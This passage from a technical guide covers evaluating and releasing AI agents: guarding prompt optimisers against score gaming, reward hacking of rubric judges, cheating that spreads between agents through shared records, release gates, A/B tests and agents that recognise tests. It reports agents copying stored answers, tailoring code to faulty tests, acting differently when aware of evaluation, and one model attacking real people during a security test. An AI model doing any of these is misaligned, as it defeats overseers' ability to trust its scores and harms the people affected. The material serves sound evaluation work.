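| Isolated test environment | The agent has no access to earlier results or other files that contain answers. | Copying stored answers | Answers that remain within the agent's reach |
| Separate roles | One model diagnoses failures, another drafts edits and a third reviews them. Only a coordinating agent can apply an edit. | An optimiser approving its own edits | An edit that persuades the reviewer |
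| Fixed checks | Code rejects edits that break set rules, even if the reviewer approves them. | Broken prompts and piles of memorised examples | Faults that no rule covers |
| Frozen held-out set | The coordinator splits the cases once and reads only the overall pass rate on the held-out ones. | Overfitting to the cases the optimiser reads | Faults that affect both sets |
| Impossible test case | The expected answer is one that no honest analysis could produce, so a pass triggers an audit. | Copying answers by any route | An agent that copies answers to some cases but not this one |

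The fixed checks limit each change to one new example and two edits, or five edits when the diagnosis calls for a larger restructuring. They also reject text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still works with the required output format. But limiting the number of edits doesn't limit their effect. Wahi notes in the second paper that a single line can change an agent's behaviour substantially.

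The idea for the impossible case came from a contract case that accidentally required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible agent would do this, so passing the case exposed the agents that had stored answers. A developer who adds such a case should leave it out of the reported score so that an honest agent can still get full marks.

Isolation is harder when an agent needs files or web access to do its job, because removing them would change the task. It is better to give the agent the tools a user would give it, in a fresh environment that contains nothing from the evaluation.

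A wrong label can get past all five safeguards. In the tax incident, the edit made the agent worse, but re-running the test would have shown an improvement, because the optimiser had based the edit on the same wrong label that determined the score. The developer needs to audit the labels and take particular care with any edit that deletes a rule.

### What the safeguards caught

Over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation on ten suites, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals.

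| Reason | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The model reviewer had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the test therefore accounted for almost half the total.

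Some of the other entries are less impressive. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples per round while the check allowed only one. The placeholder entry refers to the broken judge prompt. The selection step had promoted that prompt and a person caught it later, so it may not belong in a count of what the safeguards stopped. Wahi didn't run the same searches without the safeguards, so the total can't show how many bad changes they prevented.

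The evidence from the held-out sets is also thin. On the largest suite, one search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is only two cases, and McNemar's test would give p = 0.5 even if no case got worse. Wahi nevertheless considers the result good evidence that the improvement generalises. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had none.

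The fixed checks are still worth having because they use almost no compute. In that search, diagnosing failures, drafting edits and reviewing them used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million.

Wahi lists 11 types of failure and marks three as having no mechanical remedy. One of the three is a judge that gets its priorities wrong. In one case, the judge failed an agent for not reporting a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly reported an illegal 36-month contract term. Another is a judge that requires particular wording, such as one that rejected a valid explanation because it lacked an expected phrase.

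The only remedy for leniency is to cap the score whenever the judge confirms a serious defect, and this remedy is partial and untested. A cap would have helped when the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded its errors. The judge had praised the library's error handling as defensive.

The reviewer that approves edits is also a language model and can make the same mistakes. When it rejects an edit, the optimiser sees the objections and can try again up to three times, so the final version may satisfy the reviewer without being any better.

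### Would a better judge be enough?

Many of these failures involve weak judges or crude grading code, and better judges would prevent some of them. Zeng and colleagues repaired several benchmarks by replacing exact matching with model judges that accepted any answer with the right meaning. A better judge might also have given no credit for the favourite terms in Wahi's second incident.

A better judge would not have prevented the other three incidents. The stored answers matched what the judge had been told to accept, the wrong tax label would have misled any judge that followed it, and a fault in the program that read the judge's output promoted the broken prompt.

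In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to score its answers against rubrics. At regular intervals, a panel of three frontier models checked the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as met, and the researchers calculated the share that all three rejected.

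| Newly credited items that the whole panel rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The strong judge made far fewer exploitable mistakes. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

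But both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. The most common, at about a third of the cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement. In another fifth, the judges accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point the rubric required.

Even the strong judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. After a model was trained with that judge, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mostly on completeness and on rubric items that reward an answer for mentioning something. It had got worse at factual correctness, conciseness and relevance, which the rubrics covered less well.

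All the judges in this study were models, so people might not share their preference for the original answers. Still, the result fits the other evidence. A better judge makes fewer errors when applying the rubric, but the developer also has to fix missing requirements, wrong labels and faulty code.

*RubricArmor* (2026) takes this approach and repairs the rubric before training begins. Yang and colleagues instead make a flawed rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of its items at each training step. A trick that satisfies one item earns nothing when that item is missing. Late in training, this raised the average score from the stronger judge by 1 to 2 points on the medical test and 6 to 7 on the science test. The science score still fell at least 16 points from its peak, so the method slowed the gaming but didn't stop it.

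### Signs that a score is being gamed

A developer can look for these signs during a search, before deciding which version to keep:

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's score rises while a second judge's falls | The optimiser is exploiting the first judge. | Read answers on which the two judges disagree most. |
| The agent passes an impossible case or suddenly scores 100% | The agent has found stored answers. | Search its trajectory for where the answers came from. |
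| One edit raises scores on most queries | The test has a shortcut, or the old agent had a basic fault. | Add only that edit to the old agent and see how much of the gain returns. |
| The score rises but a direct count doesn't, such as defects found | The agent has learned to please the judge. | Have people compare old and new answers without knowing which is which. |
| Many answers suddenly get the same score | The scoring program is filling in missing values. | Count how many of the judge's outputs it could read. |
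| Answers grow longer or start to follow one template | The judge rewards the style. | Shorten or reword some answers without changing their content, and score them again. |
| An edit removes a rule | A label may be wrong. | Ask an expert whether the rule was correct. |

The second judge should come from a different model family. If it's stricter than the first, its scores will be lower throughout, but strictness alone can't explain why they fall while the first judge's rise. Yang and colleagues note that the scores could also diverge without gaming if the second judge's errors change as the answers change. People should therefore read some of the answers before concluding that the optimiser is gaming the score.

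The second judge also shouldn't influence which changes are kept, or the optimiser may start exploiting it too. Using it only at intervals keeps the cost down. In Yang and colleagues' study, the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. If the second judge's score has peaked, the developer can go back to the version from that point.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

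When agents share a record of their work, one agent's successful cheat can be copied by the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task honestly.

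Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the record didn't show which work the system had accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheat in the record copied it. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% did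 when the record marked it as accepted.

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in the record, it reported the faulty test instead. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may differ for other work.

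The finding matters for optimisers such as Meta-Harness, which let a coding agent read earlier versions and their scores. If one of those versions got a high score by cheating, the agent sees the cheat recorded as a success. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop others from copying it.

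## Releasing a change and checking it in use

A new version that beats the current one on held-out queries may still be worse on qualities the optimiser wasn't set to improve, and no real user has tried it yet. The developer therefore checks every metric before release, then gives the new version to a small share of users and compares them with users who still have the old one.

### The last check before release

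The developer sets a limit on how much worse each metric may get, including cost and response time, and then scores both versions on all of them. For the search agent, the limits might be a drop of 5 points for clarity and 2 for accuracy.

Ren and Ahn propose a *release gate* that blocks any version that breaks a fixed rule or shows a significant decline on another metric. But in a small test, a real decline is rarely statistically significant, so the gate lets most harmful changes through. Suppose that out of 200 queries, ten improve and 12 get worse. The pass rate falls by one point, which isn't significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.6 to +3.6 points, so the true fall could be more than 5 points. It is safer to release a version only if the whole interval stays within the largest decline allowed.

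Few developers have enough queries to rule out a small decline before release. If two versions are equally good but score differently on 11% of queries, Miller's formula, with the fall to be ruled out in place of the gain, gives about 345 queries for a fall of 5 points and about 2,160 for a fall of 2.

Some decisions also need a person. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. The team kept a set of 19 test cases based on failures they had seen. The existing model passed all 19, but the new one failed one by duplicating code. They released the new model anyway because it was better at completing code and they judged that the failure would have little effect on users.

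### Releasing to a few users

A live comparison of two versions, with users assigned at random, is called an *A/B test*. It usually goes as follows:

1. Assign users at random, and keep each user on the same version throughout.
2. Give the new version to a small share of them.
3. Compare the two groups over the same period, so that a holiday or an outage affects both.
4. Widen the release or withdraw it, following a rule written beforehand.

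*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank releases and monitors changes to its support agents. Each new version of its card-delivery agent started with 1% of traffic. The team watches customer satisfaction, errors, transfers to human staff, and the share of requests resolved without staff. It needs to check these together, because an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing every difficult customer to a person.

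Withdrawing a version of an agent doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. So an agent that makes payments or bookings may need a person to approve its actions, or a smaller first release than an agent that only answers questions.

Live results are also subject to the winner's curse, where the candidate with the best result tends to have been helped by chance. Gong and colleagues tested 24 candidates in live experiments, used the results to choose which models to release, and reported those same results for the released models. They acknowledge that this can inflate the apparent gains. A developer can get an unbiased figure by testing the chosen model again in a new experiment.

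### How small a problem can a gate detect?

Ren and Ahn tested their gate on the logs of SharpInsight, their business-analysis agent. They split its users into two random halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference the gate reported was a false alarm. A simple test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits.

Checking seven metrics explains only part of this. If each metric had about a 5% chance of a false alarm and the data were independent, about 30% of splits would have at least one false alarm. The rest comes mainly from treating related turns as independent, since a few heavy users can shift a group's average. Ren and Ahn then grouped the turns by user and used half the splits to set a threshold for each metric. On the other half, the false alarm rate was 4.5%.

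To see what this stricter gate would miss, they damaged the logs of one half of the users, for example by blanking answers. The table shows how large a problem had to be for the gate to detect it 80% of the time.

| Metric | Normal level | Smallest increase detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed answers | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Failed deep reports | 8.0% | 9.7 points |
| Response time for normal answers | 40 seconds | 46% |
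| Repeated requests | 13.6% | 18.1 points |
| Repeated requests after a failure | 51.5% | 35.5 points |
| Naming the operating company unprompted | 1.6% | 2.1 points |
| Using a file-summary template when there is no file | 1.1% | 1.5 points |

The share of failed answers would have to almost double before the gate could reliably detect the change. These figures assume an even split of 1,136 users. If only 5% of them had the new version, the uncertainty would be about 2.3 times as large, and the smallest detectable rise in failed answers would be roughly 7 percentage points. A service with SharpInsight's traffic gains little statistical evidence from a 5% release, though the small release does limit the harm while people read the answers. Nubank, with more than 100 million customers, can learn much more from a 1% release.

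The test left out answer quality, which Ren and Ahn measure only on samples. It also spread the damage randomly across users, whereas a real defect may affect one type of request. Ren and Ahn had not yet put an actual fix through the gate, but they had planned three, including one that makes the agent ask for clarification when a request is very short.

### Why test scores and user outcomes differ

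That fix addresses a problem that a written test set could easily miss. SharpInsight's users sometimes typed only one or two characters, and the agent could respond with a report of more than 10,000 characters. Requests of one to five characters failed 7.3% of the time, about twice the overall rate.

Live systems also fail in ways that a test environment may not reproduce. Nubank's product-explanation agent raised customer satisfaction by 12.3 points, but the share of requests it resolved without staff fell by 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute this drop to temporary failures in calls to the language model. Google Cloud's evaluation tools can simulate some of these faults, such as server errors and delays.

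Technical monitoring finds only some problems. When Ren and Ahn examined 107 SharpInsight sessions, 55 had at least one problem, but checks for technical failures flagged only 6 of them. The other 49 had problems such as users repeating themselves or the agent breaking its instructions. The share would probably differ in ordinary traffic, because the sample contained many difficult sessions and language models made most of the judgements. The technical checks were also weak, finding only a third of the failures that the models found.

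Small failure rates add up for people who use an agent often. 3.6% of SharpInsight's answers failed, but 10.3% of its users got at least one failed answer.

Many users never say whether an answer helped. In SharpInsight's logs, 63% of sessions contained a single question, and someone who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. Ren and Ahn look at the user's next session. After a failed session, 38.6% of next sessions repeated the earlier request, compared with 6.4% after a successful one. But 28.5% of single-question sessions had no next session in the logs, and Ren and Ahn count these as unknown instead of assuming success.

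Users came back after a median of 9 minutes when a session had failed and 18.2 hours when it had succeeded. A developer who stopped measuring after an hour would therefore see mostly users the agent had failed, and might take their quick return as a sign that they liked the agent.

### Do test scores predict live results?

A few studies have compared test scores with live experiments. Besides the Nubank and Copilot studies, *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes strategies for A/B tests, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* uses past headline experiments from the media site Upworthy.

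| Source | What the researchers compared | Test score | Live result | Relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | 11 versions of a card-delivery agent | Failure rate according to model judges | Customer satisfaction | "Strong", with no coefficient given |
| *A/B Agent* | Proposed strategies | Overall score from a model judge | Outcome of the A/B test | Correlation of 0.67 |
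| Gong and colleagues | 20 versions of a code-editing system | Five benchmarks | Suggestions accepted, dismissed or kept | None significant after correction |
| *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* | 183 pairs of headlines | Clarity according to a model judge | Clicks | Correlation of about 0.15 |

The size of the changes probably explains some of the disagreement. Nubank's first version could only look up articles and transfer customers to staff, while later ones could track a card and send a replacement. Improvements that large are likely to show up in any sensible test. The Copilot candidates were more alike. The correlations also came from only eight to ten experiments in each phase. With ten experiments, a correlation of 0.6 could easily arise by chance, so the study doesn't show that the benchmarks were useless.

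It also matters whether the test and the live metric measure the same thing. The headline judge rewarded clarity and penalised withholding information to attract clicks, so it's unsurprising that its scores barely predicted clicks. One Copilot benchmark gave points for useful suggestions. Versions that scored higher on it tended to show more suggestions, and users also dismissed more of them (correlations of 0.84 and 0.60 in the two phases).

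The released Copilot model completed code more accurately than its predecessor on all three parts of a benchmark, but when Gong and colleagues first tried it live, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than a control group and kept 12% fewer of the suggested characters after five minutes. The benchmark had compared it with the previous model alone, while the control group also had a separate model for completing code. The researchers then changed how the editor displayed and timed suggestions, and in a new experiment the same model had 10% fewer dismissals than the control group. That reduction wasn't significant after correction for the number of metrics, but the contrast between the two experiments suggests that the display mattered a great deal, and a test of the model's output can't measure its effect.

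### When a score is enough to release a change

A developer with records of many past changes can estimate when a test score is good enough to skip the A/B test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* gives an invented example of a support agent. Past changes raised its test score by an average of 0.5 points and the share of tickets it resolved by 0.05 points. The true test-score gains explain 60% of the variation in the true live gains. For a new change, the prediction is:

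expected live gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (test-score gain − 0.5)

The true live gain varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. If a change raises the test score by 2.94 points, the expected live gain is 0.28 points, and there is a 10% chance that the change has no benefit or does harm. A developer who accepts that risk can release any change that raises the test score by at least 2.94 points, drop any that lowers it by at least 3.02, and run A/B tests on the rest. Even with such a strong relationship, 80% of changes still need an A/B test. For the headlines, the threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change needed an A/B test.

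Measurement error can hide a useful relationship. In the support example, a typical amount of error would make the test scores appear to explain 24% of the variation instead of 60%. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the known error from both sets of results.

The past changes must also be similar to the new one. If adding tools raises both test scores and live results more than editing wording does, scores and results will be correlated across all the changes, even if the scores can't predict which wording edit will work. Nubank's results may partly reflect this. The relationship also differed between its agents. Satisfaction rose by 37 points for the card-delivery agent when test failures fell by 20 to 25 points, but by 40 points for the debt agent when they fell by only 3.5.

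Once test scores decide which changes are released, the highest- and lowest-scoring changes no longer get an A/B test, so the developer stops collecting evidence on whether the scores still predict live results. The developer can fix this by A/B testing a random sample of the highest- and lowest-scoring changes.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. That doesn't necessarily change what it does, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). But in Anthropic's own behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

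The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested models in a setting that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence that called the setting a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence barely changed the previous version's rate (57% to 53%). The result is tentative because it comes from one setting and a couple of days' work.

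These findings are weak evidence about ordinary quality queries. The setting peralice used was designed to tempt models to cheat, whereas a question about a refund policy looks much more like everyday use. Recognising a test won't help an agent find a page that its search tool can't reach. But it might lead the agent to check more sources, admit uncertainty more often or ask before taking an action, so recognition is more likely to distort scores for conduct than scores for factual accuracy.

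A developer can run the same queries with and without a sentence saying that they are a test. If the scores differ, telling the agent about the test changes how it behaves, but matching scores don't prove that it behaves the same way in real use. It also helps to replay real requests in the test environment and compare the answers with those that users received.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when the model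 believes nothing is real.

### Turning live failures into test queries

An agent can get worse after release even if nobody edits it. In an example from Microsoft, an agent that answers staff questions about company policy falls to 90% accuracy after a knowledge-base update because it starts retrieving outdated documents. The developer should therefore rerun the regression suite before each release, after any change to the agent's data or tools, and on a schedule.

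The evaluator can also score live conversations, but these usually have no reference answers. Google Cloud distinguishes metrics that need a reference, such as an exact match, from those that don't, such as helpfulness. Accuracy is therefore hard to monitor automatically on live traffic, so people need to check a sample.

Repeated requests, complaints, transfers to staff and low scores all help to find failures. Since these signals miss some failures, people should also read a random sample of other conversations. To turn a failure into a test query, the developer can:

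1. Have a person confirm what went wrong.
2. Remove personal details, but keep the user's wording where possible.
3. Save the documents and tool results the agent had at the time, so that the failure can recur in the test.
4. Write and check a reference answer.
5. Add the query to the development set.

Developers shouldn't use queries collected this way to estimate the agent's success rate, since they chose those queries because the agent failed on them. Scores on these queries may not predict live results either. Among the later Copilot candidates, scores on the 19 cases had almost no correlation with how many suggestions users accepted or kept. Gong and colleagues still found the cases useful for screening out known faults.

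New kinds of request can also make a scorer less reliable. Ren and Ahn wrote a keyword rule to detect when users repeat a request. On SharpInsight, 94% of its detections were correct and it found 46% of the repeats. On public conversations with a general-purpose assistant, 75% of its detections were correct and it found 21% of the repeats.

The developer should check the judge against people again after changing its model or rubric, after a substantial change to the agent, and when users start asking for different things. Another check is also worthwhile if the judge's scores stay level while more users repeat their requests or ask for a person.
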